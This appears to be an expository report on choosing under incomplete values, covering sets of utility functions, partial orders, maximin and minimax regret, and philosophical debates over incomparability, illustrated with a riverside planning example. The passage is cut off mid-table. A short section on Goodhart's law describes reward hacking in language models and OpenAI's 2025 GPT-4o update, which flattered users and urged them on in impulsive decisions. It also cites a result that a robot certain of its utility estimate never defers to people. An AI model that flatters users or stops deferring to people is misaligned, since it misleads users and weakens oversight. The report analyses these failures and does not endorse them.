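# Choosing and optimizing when values are incomplete: sets of utility functions and partial orders as objectives

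## What it means to optimize for values that do not settle every comparison

Decision theory, economics and AI research share a standard account of choice. An agent, which may be a person, a company or a program, compares its options, preferring one to another or considering the two equally good. If these preferences are orderly enough, a single *utility function* can represent all of them by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. An optimizer is an agent that searches for the option with the highest number.

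This account assumes *completeness*, meaning that of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Human values may not be complete. A person can care about two things, know a good deal about both, and still have no view on how much of one would make up for a loss of the other. Since the 1940s, economists, philosophers, operations researchers and, more recently, AI researchers have therefore studied optimizers with a weaker objective, either a set of utility functions or a ranking that does not compare every pair of options.

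### Six plans for a riverside site

Suppose a town owns a riverside site with some cottages and a meadow, and the council asks a planning assistant, a computer program, to propose a use for it. The residents care about homes and open land but have no settled rate for trading one against the other. So the council gives the assistant two utility functions for scoring whole plans. One, u1, puts homes first, and the other, u2, puts open land first. The council regards both as fair readings of the town's values, so together they form the *admissible set*, the set of utility functions that count as acceptable readings of those values.

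| Plan | What happens to the site | u1 (homes first) | u2 (open land first) | u3 (flooding; not yet written down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Nothing new | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| A | Apartment blocks and parking throughout | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| B | Most cottages come down for a large park | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| C | The river wall goes; terraces and gardens along the water | 5 | 6 | -20 |
| D | A few new homes on high ground, a park below | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
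| E | Repaired cottages and a planted meadow | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2 |

The assistant has only u1 and u2, since nobody in the town has yet thought of the reading in the last column. N is the *default option*, what happens if the agent does nothing new. On u1 and u2 respectively, N scores 4 and 4, plan C scores 5 and 6, D scores 4.5 and 7.5, and E scores 4.2 and 5.5. C, D and E are all *unanimous improvements* on N, meaning that no admissible utility function rates them below the default and at least one rates them above it. A is not, because it gains six points on u1 but loses four on u2. B is not either, because it gains on u2 but loses on u1.

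This test never adds a u1 score to a u2 score, so the same three plans would pass if the council doubled every u2 score. This matters because nobody has established how many u1 points one u2 point is worth.

C and D both beat E under both utility functions, but the assistant cannot rank C against D, because C is ahead on u1 (5 to 4.5) and behind on u2 (6 to 7.5). Such a pair is a *preference gap*, in which neither option is better, the two are not equal, and a small improvement to one does not settle the comparison. If C improves slightly, to 5.1 and 6.1, it beats the old C under both functions but still cannot be ranked against D. C would have to gain 1.5 points on u2 to be at least as good as D under both. In a tie, by contrast, a small improvement to one option does settle the comparison. For example, two plans that differ only in the color of the park benches are tied, and if one becomes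 slightly cheaper, it is the better plan.

Philosophers also use this test without any scoring scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (revised by Andersson and Hsieh, 2025) illustrates it with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but to many people it does not seem so. Philosophers dispute whether this reveals a real gap in the comparison or only vague words and missing knowledge.

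The six plans form fifteen pairs, of which u1 and u2 settle five and leave ten open. The result is a *partial order*, a consistent ranking that may contain preference gaps. Consistency requires, among other things, that if D beats E and E beats N, then D beats N. *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) gives the general definition. A family U of functions represents a preference when, for all options x and y, x is at least as good as y exactly if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. A single function cannot represent an incomplete preference, because any two numbers can be compared.

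The utility functions in such a set need not belong to different people. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions a decision maker unsure of their own future tastes, a group of agents treated as one decision maker, and a car buyer who has to weigh price against safety and style. The mathematics is the same in each case, but what the agent should do when the set leaves two options unranked may well differ, since someone unsure of their tastes can wait and find out, while the car buyer may have nothing more to learn.

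### Why human values may leave comparisons open

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either one better. A utility function must still give each a number, which assumes that the person always has an exchange rate between freedom and security. The paper cites experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people's preferences were incomplete, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations of what people prefer.

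Their practical worry is that an AI system with complete preferences may reliably promote some careers or forms of society over others before people have formed any preference among them. They grant that a utility function has the great advantage of being compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons would be enormous and useless in a new situation. They also grant that nobody yet knows how to engineer incomplete preferences into AI at scale.

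A second line of evidence comes from people trying to answer hard questions. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model one person as holding several utility functions at once. They distinguish indifference from conflict, which both look like indecision. Someone choosing whether a trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent because they have hardly any reason either way, while someone choosing between their mother and 1000 strangers is conflicted because they have strong reasons on both sides.

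Flanigan and Si then reexamined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation. One question asked participants to compare a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent with a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," one participant said. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 transcripts, and in 8 of them on at least two of the three questions. These signs included hedging and self-correction, but people also hedge when they lack information or have not finished thinking. The interviews therefore show that hard comparisons are common, but are weaker evidence that the underlying values contain gaps.

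### Goodhart's law

Incomplete values can be more than a minor nuisance because optimizing a slightly wrong utility function can lead to choices that are more than slightly wrong. Goodhart's law gives reason to expect this. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. As Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* notes, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the familiar short form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

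*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the law in terms of a goal G, which the optimizer cannot observe directly, and a measurable *proxy* M. The optimizer keeps only those states of the world in which M is above some threshold. If M equals G plus random error, the selected states have a high G on average, but they also have a high error, so G is predictably lower than M suggests. This happens with any inexact measure. On its own, the effect is mild, because G still increases, though by less than expected.

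The problem gets worse when selection reaches states unlike any in which people observed the link between M and G. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this in language models. Early in training, a high proxy score goes along with real quality. Strong optimization then drives the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The severity depends on how often the error takes extreme values. According to results collected in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful while extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. This report uses *Goodhart failure* for the harmful case, in which strong optimization of a proxy makes the thing it stood for worse.

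In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them on in impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models to increase scores called reward signals, and that for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks are a sensible proxy for a good answer, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. It began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after the release date OpenAI gives.

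The clicks were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The company had combined several standards for a good answer in certain proportions, and the model changed when those proportions shifted. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also conceded that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference."

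### How a single utility function fills the gaps

The town would make the same mistake if its council replaced the two utility functions with a single weighted sum, w times u1 plus (1 − w) times u2, for some w between 0 and 1. Plan A would then score 10w, B 12 − 10w, C 6 − w, D 7.5 − 3w, E 5.5 − 1.3w, and N always 4. A scores highest when w is above 0.6, and B when w is below 0.6. At exactly 0.6, A and B tie at 6 points, with D just behind at 5.7.

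So for every possible weight, the assistant chooses one of the two extreme plans, and each is worse than doing nothing on one of the readings that the council had accepted as fair. Changing the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 replaces a park with apartment blocks, though nothing in the town's values determines the weight. Those values don't rank A against B. The weighted sum adds a ranking, and the optimizer picks whichever plan scores highest under it.

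A weighted sum does not always choose badly. With scores of 5 and 8, plan D would win for weights between about 0.57 and 0.62. If the residents did have an exchange rate, and it came to w = 0.3, B would be the right plan and rejecting it would be a loss. The failure comes from treating an arbitrary weight as if it were information about what the residents value. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it holds that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no correct weights exist. That conclusion depends on Berlin's view of values, which is influential but not settled. The weaker claim that a designer may not know the weights is enough to explain the failure.

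Weights often get in without anyone choosing them. Developers commonly train language models on data from people who see two answers and must pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model the case where the two answers are in fact incomparable to the person. They assume that the person chooses by using a mental weight that varies a little from one occasion to the next. If a resident's weight on u1 averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they pick A over N about 84 percent of the time, because A wins whenever the weight exceeds 0.4. They always pick D over N, because D is better on both functions. To a learning algorithm, the choices between A and N look like those of a person with one utility function who makes mistakes.

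Benavoli and colleagues prove a result that matters for safety. In their model, if a robot treats its estimate of a person's utility as certain when that person's values are incomplete, deferring to the person's judgment is never the robot's best choice. They call the current practice "flawed from the start" and want people to be able to report that two options are incomparable. Simulations by Flanigan and Si suggest a more moderate verdict on forced answers, which harmed learning greatly on some measures and modestly on others.

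Small errors of this kind matter more as the optimizer gets stronger. According to the argument that human value is "fragile", optimizing the world for a modified version of an accurate description of human values can produce a world that is worthless by the original description. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009.

### Protection and freezing

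The town example gives some reason to hope that an admissible set protects against Goodhart failures. Both plans that the weighted sums picked, A and B, fail the test of unanimous improvement, because a plan cannot pass by doing very well on one reading at the expense of the other. But u1 and u2 are also proxies for what people care about, and an optimizer can exploit two proxies just as it can exploit one. Manheim and Garrabrant work out only the case of a single measure, but they remark in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics. If the council has left out a utility function that matters, the set is *misspecified*, and the assistant may choose C, including its river wall, because C is an improvement under every function it was given.

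Such an objective may also leave the agent with nothing to do. Requiring unanimity gives each utility function a veto, however small the loss it measures. A plan that scored 100 on u1 and 3.9 on u2 would not count as an improvement on N. The model of Flanigan and Si is less strict, since a person in it still reaches a decision when the reasons on one side far outweigh those on the other. Adding readings to the set makes it less likely that something important is missing, but it also adds vetoes. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, the robot stays undecided and does not act when no option dominates. The extreme case is *freezing*, in which a rule permits only the default option. The town's assistant is not frozen, since u1 and u2 permit three ways to improve on N, but it has no instruction for choosing between C and D.

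## 1944 to 2004: The first decision rules and utility theory without completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of choice its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), though they already had doubts about completeness. Their book shows how to derive numbers from preferences. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and can have either a cup of coffee or a coin toss between tea and milk. If they choose the coffee, the step from milk to coffee must be bigger for them than the step from coffee to tea. An observer can measure the two steps exactly by changing the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a 70 percent chance of tea, coffee lies 70 percent of the way from milk to tea.

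The method works only if the person has an answer at any odds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that people may not always be able to decide which of two things they prefer. They called it "very dubious" whether assuming completeness was appropriate or even convenient, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. They thought that a theory without it was possible, with several numbers for each option instead of one, but they considered it messier and did not work it out. Working it out took sixty years, and in the meantime statisticians studying a different problem invented two rules for choosing when several scores rank the options differently.

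### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald studied decision makers who know what they want but don't know the state of the world or the probabilities of its possible states. For example, a farmer may know what each crop would be worth in a wet year and in a dry one, but not which kind of year is coming. Wald took his rule, *maximin*, from von Neumann's theory of two-player games. As *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains, he replaced the opponent with Nature and had the decision maker assume that Nature would do its worst. In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed an alternative, *minimax regret*.

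Both rules work on a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world. Later researchers kept the table and put utility functions in the columns, including the AI researchers who wrote planning algorithms for unknown reward functions (utility functions that score each step of a plan). For a menu X of options and an admissible set U, the rules are:

- Maximin: choose the x in X with the highest worst score, min over u in U of u(x).
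- Minimax regret: the regret of x under u is its shortfall from the best option on the menu, r(x, u) = max over z in X of u(z) − u(x). Choose the x with the smallest worst regret, max over u in U of r(x, u).

On the town's six plans, the best available score is 10 on u1 (plan A) and 12 on u2 (plan B), which gives these figures:

| Plan | u1 | u2 | Worst score | Regret on u1 | Regret on u2 | Largest regret |
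|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 6 | **5** | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | **5.5** |
| E | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Maximin picks C, and minimax regret picks D. Both rules reject the extreme plans A and B, which every weighted sum of u1 and u2 favored. Both also choose between C and D, which the test of unanimous improvement could not do.

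The case for regret is that maximin can base its choice on a scenario in which the decisions barely differ. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a disaster scenario that gives every decision a high cost. Maximin then picks whichever decision is least bad in the disaster, even if the difference is tiny and that decision does poorly in every other scenario. Regret subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss. The paper also compares the rules on problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret, about 4 percent lower.

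### What happens when a plan is withdrawn or a unit changes

Suppose the developer behind plan B withdraws it. The best remaining score on u2 is then 7.5 instead of 12. The largest regret of C falls from 6 to 5, while that of D stays at 5.5 because it comes from u1. Minimax regret now picks C instead of D, so the presence of B on the list determined the choice between C and D, even though B would not have been built. A developer who wanted D to win would have a reason to submit B as a decoy. Anderson and Zachary warn of this kind of gaming where a planner chooses among projects from several firms.

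If B stays and A is withdrawn, the best score on u1 falls from 10 to 5, and B's largest regret drops to 3, the lowest of any remaining plan. Minimax regret then selects B, which clears most of the cottages for a park and scores lower on u1 than doing nothing. So the rule had avoided an extreme plan only because the opposite extreme was also available.

Comparing options two at a time does not help, because choosing the one with the smaller maximum regret can then produce a cycle. Suppose three options score (0, 1, 3), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) under three utility functions. When the first two are compared, their maximum regrets are 3 and 2, so the second wins. The third beats the second by the same margin, and the first beats the third.

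Maximin does not have this problem with menus, because a plan's worst score does not depend on the other plans. However, rescaling one of the utility functions can change its choice. If the council divides every u2 score by two, C scores 5 and 3 while D scores 4.5 and 3.75. D now has the higher worst score, so maximin switches from C to D, while minimax regret switches from D to C. If the council instead divides the original u2 scores by ten, every u2 score is lower than every u1 score. Maximin then uses only the u2 scores and picks B, the plan with the highest one.

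This problem hardly arises when the columns are states of the world, because one utility function with one unit fills the whole table. When the columns are different utility functions, choosing their units reintroduces the exchange rate that the town did not have. Unanimity needs no common unit, and whether C is better than N on every utility function doesn't depend on whether B is on the list.

### Milnor's axioms

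In *Games Against Nature* (1951), a research memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954, the mathematician John Milnor compared rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. One axiom, a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that a new option never change the order of the existing ones. Minimax regret violates it, as plan B shows. Another axiom requires that the order stay the same if every option gains or loses the same amount in one column. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom because regrets are differences between scores, but maximin violates it. If every u2 score falls by 2, the worst score of C drops to 4 while that of D stays at 4.5, so maximin now ranks D above C.

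Milnor showed that only one rule, the plain average of the columns, satisfies both axioms while also ordering all the options, treating the columns alike and preferring an option that is better in every column. But the average has its own defect, since it changes when someone lists the same column twice. The town's equal-weight average picks B, with 7 points. If a clerk enters the homes-first reading a second time, its share of the weight rises to two thirds, and the average picks A.

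Unanimity satisfies all of these axioms except the requirement that a rule rank every pair of options. For a set of utility functions with no common unit, dropping that requirement seems to give up the least.

Later work has mostly repaired the axioms instead of the rules. The economist Jörg Stoye characterized minimax regret with a weaker condition. If in each column some existing option, not necessarily the same one each time, scores at least as well as a new option, then adding the new option must not change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. This condition covers adding plan E to the town's list, but not adding B. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) still builds on a condition of this kind. For maximin, Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out the rule only if the ranges of scores in different columns overlap. They do not overlap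 when the town's u2 scores are divided by ten.

### Aumann's single function

The economist Robert Aumann returned to von Neumann and Morgenstern's doubt in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), which developed a theory parallel to theirs without assuming that any two alternatives are comparable. He found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. In one of his examples, a person prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, and prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed, but cannot name the exact odds at which the preference flips.

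Aumann looked for a single utility function that fits such a person. If they prefer p to q, p must have the higher expected utility, and if they are indifferent, the two must be equal. But p may also have the higher expected utility when the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent. For the town's plans, u1 + u2 is a function of this kind. It gives C, D and E more points than N, as it should, but it also gives A 10 points and N 8, although the town's values do not rank A and N. Someone who sees only the sums can't tell which rankings come from the town's values.

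Maximizing an Aumann function leads to a *maximal option*, one that no single other option beats under every admissible utility function. In the town example, that option is B, with 14 points. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore act like an ordinary optimizer without contradicting any of its preferences. Aumann's approach doesn't protect against Goodhart failures, though, because the agent is still maximizing a single number.

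In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The journal recorded another corrigendum in 2019.

### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, published in 2004, replaced Aumann's one function with a set. The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. It has three conditions:

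- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- *Independence*: if p is at least as good as q, then a lottery that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise is at least as good as one that gives q with probability λ and the same r otherwise. If D is better than E, a coin toss between D and N is at least as good as one between E and N.
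- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q at every step while both change gradually, the same holds at the end point. This rules out, for instance, a council that cares about open land only to break exact ties in homes.

A preference satisfies these conditions exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p is at least as good as q if and only if p has at least as much expected utility as q under every u in U. The outcomes must form a compact space, such as any finite list or a range of sums of money between two fixed limits.

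*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which its three authors had circulated in 2002 under a pseudonym, as Manolo (2002), contains the proof, which is geometric. Each lottery is a point, and whenever p is at least as good as q, an arrow runs from q to p. Independence implies that only an arrow's direction matters, not its length or starting point, so all the arrows can be drawn from one point, where they fill a cone. Continuity implies that the cone includes its own edges. If p is not at least as good as q, the arrow from q to p lies outside the cone, and a flat surface through the cone's tip can separate the two. That surface corresponds to a utility function that respects all the person's preferences but scores p below q. U is the set of all utility functions that respect the preferences. If the preferences were complete, the cone would fill half the space, only one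 surface would fit, and U would contain only the utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

For some years, it was an open question how much continuity the theorem needs. With finitely many outcomes, a weaker condition that involves only mixtures of two lotteries at a time is enough. McCarthy and colleagues showed that this condition is not enough with infinitely many outcomes, and they found a further condition that, combined with it, is. The issue makes no practical difference for an optimizer with a finite list of outcomes.

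Independence matters more, because the theorem covers rankings of lotteries over plans as well as rankings of plans. A coin toss between A and B averages 6 on both u1 and u2, while C scores 5 and 6. If u1 and u2 are von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, so that averages are meaningful, the coin toss beats C on u1 and ties it on u2. A lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B beats D on both, by 4.67 to 4.5 and 8 to 7.5. So an optimizer that ranks by unanimity and may choose at random can prefer a gamble between the two extreme plans to either compromise, although each extreme plan is worse than doing nothing on one of the two readings. The council could avoid this by requiring every possible result of a lottery to pass the test, but it would then give up independence.

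### How far the set is unique

An ordinary utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit. Dubra and colleagues prove a similar result for sets of utility functions. Two sets represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same collection of functions through four operations: multiplying a function by a positive number, adding a constant, adding functions, and taking limits.

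The town's council could therefore add the average of u1 and u2 to its admissible set, or any other weighted sum with positive weights, and the ranking would be the same. It could also halve the unit of u2. Maximin and minimax regret can give different answers after that change, as the town's scores show, so they need information that the preference does not contain. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* also uses a set of utility functions but avoids this difficulty when the outcomes are amounts of money. For each function, it finds the certain amount that is as good as a lottery, and it takes the lowest of these amounts. Dollars then serve as a common unit, which the town lacks for cottages and meadows.

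### Sets of beliefs together with sets of utilities

People can be unsure of the facts and of their values at the same time. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) had already dealt with both in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*. They were looking for foundations for robust Bayesian statistics, which uses many probability distributions instead of one. They showed that preferences satisfying their axioms can be represented by a set of expected utilities. With two further axioms, each member of the set is a pair of one probability distribution and one utility function.

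Working with pairs of a probability and a utility function makes the geometry harder. Suppose one councillor thinks a flood 90 percent likely and cares only about homes, and another thinks it 10 percent likely and cares only about open land. Averaging their expected utilities gives a function that weighs homes nine times as heavily as land if there is a flood, and land nine times as heavily as homes if there is none. Neither councillor's values depend on whether there is a flood, and no single pair produces the average. A set of pairs is therefore not closed under averaging, but the separating surfaces in the proof for lotteries rely on sets that are. Seidenfeld and colleagues could only show that the utilities in their pairs are "almost" independent of the state of the world, in a precisely defined sense. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) extends this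 family of results to pairs of probabilities and quantum states.

### From a ranking to a choice

These theorems all concern which options are better than others. In the town example, they justify treating u1 and u2 as an accurate representation of incomplete values, but they do not determine which plan the assistant should propose.

A rule for choosing need not come from a ranking. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) describes a player, Ida, who minimizes regret and finds three of her four moves equally acceptable. When one of the three becomes unavailable, only one of the other two remains acceptable. No ranking of the moves can produce this pattern, so theorists describe it with a *choice function*, which takes a menu and returns the options the agent may choose. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give axioms for choice functions directly.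 Their rule permits an option exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some pair of probability and utility functions in the set. Applied to the town's six plans, with u1 and u2 as the only admissible utility functions, the rule permits A and B and excludes both compromises.

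## 1974 to 2023: Whether two options can be neither better, worse nor equal

Aumann and the economists who followed him showed how to represent values with preference gaps, but their theorems do not establish that anyone's values have such gaps. The best-known argument that they exist comes from philosophy. Ronald de Sousa gave a version about preferences in 1974, and Joseph Raz gave one about value in the 1980s. Chang (2002) analyzed the argument step by step in *The Possibility of Parity*, calling it the *small-improvement argument*.

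### The argument and its premises

Chang's example is a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's pay. The argument has three premises:

1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the philosophy career.
2. The law career with the extra $1,000 is better than the original law career.
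3. The law career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophy career.

As with Raz's lawyer and clarinettist, if the original careers were equally good, the better-paid law career of premise 2 would be better than the philosophy career, which contradicts premise 3. So the original careers are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better.

Critics have objected least to premise 2. One objection is that extra pay only makes the law career better *as a law career*. Chang answers that the argument works just as well for a choice between public interest law and corporate law, where both options are law careers. Most critics attack premises 1 and 3. Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza objected in 2010 that these two premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. If premise 1 is plausible because the careers seem evenly matched, a bonus should make the law career better.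 If premise 3 is plausible because $1,000 is tiny beside the differences between the careers, one of them may have been better all along. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the premises removes the conflict.

The argument also relies on transitivity. Someone who insists that any two careers are comparable can keep all three premises and conclude that equality is not transitive. On this view, the philosophy career is as good as both law careers, although one law career is better than the other. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* develops this reverse argument and concludes that the small-improvement argument does not show whether to give up completeness or transitivity. Choosing between them requires independent considerations, such as whether a trader could exploit someone whose preferences are incomplete or intransitive.

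The town's plans C and D satisfy all three premises, since a slightly improved C still doesn't beat D. But that gap in the ranking exists only because the council scored the plans with two utility functions. The careers example is meant to show that gaps also occur in values nobody constructed, and philosophers disagree about whether they do.

### Ignorance or incomparability

The simplest reply is that either one career is better or they are exactly equal, and people do not know which. Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz. It undermines premise 1, because a person who cannot tell which career is better is not justified in saying that neither is.

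Chang answers with a case that leaves little room for ignorance. Someone tastes coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. The person knows everything relevant, since the question is only how the drinks taste to them. The objector can accept this and still argue that careers are different, because a person's own judgment doesn't settle which career is better.

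Chang's other reply does not depend on any particular judgment. It assumes that a single dollar of salary can never turn a career that is worse than a very different one into a career that is better. The law career is better than the philosophy career if the lawyer's pay is high enough, and worse if it is low enough. By the assumption, at some salary in between it is neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, 50 cents more would make the law career better and 50 cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar difference would then turn worse into better, which the assumption rules out. So the careers are not equally good at that salary either. The argument is valid, but someone who believes in an exact hidden ranking will reject the assumption, because they think some particular dollar does make the difference.

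Raz accepted all three premises and concluded that the two careers are incomparable. In the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that no positive relation holds between them, only negative ones such as "not better than". This reading best matches a partial order.

### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang accepts the three premises too, but denies that incomparability follows. That conclusion also requires assuming that better, worse and equal are the only ways for two things to compare. Chang proposes a fourth relation, being *on a par*, and supports it with a *chaining argument*.

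Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are both highly creative, that neither is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Now suppose Talentlessi improves in small steps, each in one respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one such step could make a comparable pair incomparable. If none does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative.

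Chang herself limits the principle. Suppose that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's, and that one state is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. A state in which two people have 10 and 9 units of well-being is then incomparable with one in which they have 9 and 10. Raising the first person in the second state from 9 to 10 makes that state better, so one small change has made an incomparable pair comparable. Chang concludes that the chaining argument applies only where people can balance the different respects against each other.

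A series of small improvements can also introduce a new consideration. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000, the median American income at the time, to $515,600, the average income of the richest 1 percent of households. At some point the raises put the lawyer in the upper class, which matters separately from the extra money. In such cases the steps differ in more than one respect, and comparability may not carry over from one to the next.

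Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects to the central step on the grounds that "comparable with" may be a vague phrase, like "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. If "comparable with" works in the same way, the fact that no single step seems to destroy comparability is no evidence that it survives all of them.

The unanimity test on the town's plans works exactly like the rule for well-being that Chang excludes. With a set of utility functions, a tiny change can therefore make a pair comparable or incomparable, which parity is supposed to rule out. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang also proves that parity is incompatible with any interval representation, which expresses an item's value as a range of numbers.

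### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

John Broome proposed in 1997 that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. Some men are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, and in the same way it may be neither true nor false that the law career is better. On this view, premises 1 and 3 seem true only because people infer "not better" from "not definitely better". *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related objection that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

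Broome went further and argued that vagueness rules out incomparability. His *collapsing principle* holds that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose the law career is incomparable with the philosophy career when law pays between about $70,000 and $90,000, and the upper limit is vague. At $90,000, it is false that philosophy is better, and neither true nor false that law is better. The principle then implies that law *is* better at $90,000, which contradicts the supposition that the case is borderline. So any zone of incomparability would need sharp boundaries. Since "better" is vague, Broome concluded that the zone contains only borderline cases.

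Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, agree that such cases are vague but reject the principle. In their example, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is already part of the statue. The statue is definitely not lighter than its original bronze, and it is not definitely false that it is heavier. By the collapsing principle, it is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then contain some but not all of the crown's bronze, which is plainly wrong. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, derives a contradiction from the principle and the existence of a borderline case, and calls the principle "either false or empty." *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* defends the principle and answers most objections,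 but ends in what it calls a stalemate because it has no better argument in the principle's favor.

The vagueness reading does not depend on the principle. *Incommensurability as vagueness* defends the reading by arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome points out that sometimes neither of two colors seems redder, yet they do not seem equally red, although nobody thinks that redness involves a clash of values.

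Chang has a different objection to the vagueness explanation. Suppose Jack must put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, into either the "bald" or the "not bald" pile. He may as well flip a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they do not disagree. But if Jack says Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and a coin flip could not settle the matter. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is a poor test of vagueness. In a long series of careers that improve by tiny steps, "good career" is surely vague, but people do not think a coin flip could settle where the good ones begin, and arguments over vague evaluative words are often serious.

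### Permissible preferences

Wlodek Rabinowicz allows two options to be neither better, worse nor equal by defining value in terms of the preferences people ought to have. One option is better if people ought to prefer it, and two options are equally good if people ought to be indifferent. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one. In the career example, one person may reasonably prefer law and another philosophy, and the second person's preference remains reasonable if the lawyer earns $1,000 more. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, also doubts Broome's claim that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and shows how to add vagueness to such a model.

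Dorr and colleagues find a flaw in the definitions, which the town's plans can illustrate. Suppose u1 and u2 represent the two permissible rankings, and a new version of plan C scores the same as the old one on u1 and one point more on u2. A person may be indifferent between the versions or may prefer the new one, so neither attitude is required. Under the definitions, the new version is then at least as good as the old one, and the old one is not at least as good as the new one, but the new one is not better. The test of unanimous improvement avoids this oddity because it counts the new version as better.

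### What a set of utility functions represents

On each reading, a function in the set stands for something different:

| Reading | Premises in doubt | What one function in the set stands for | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
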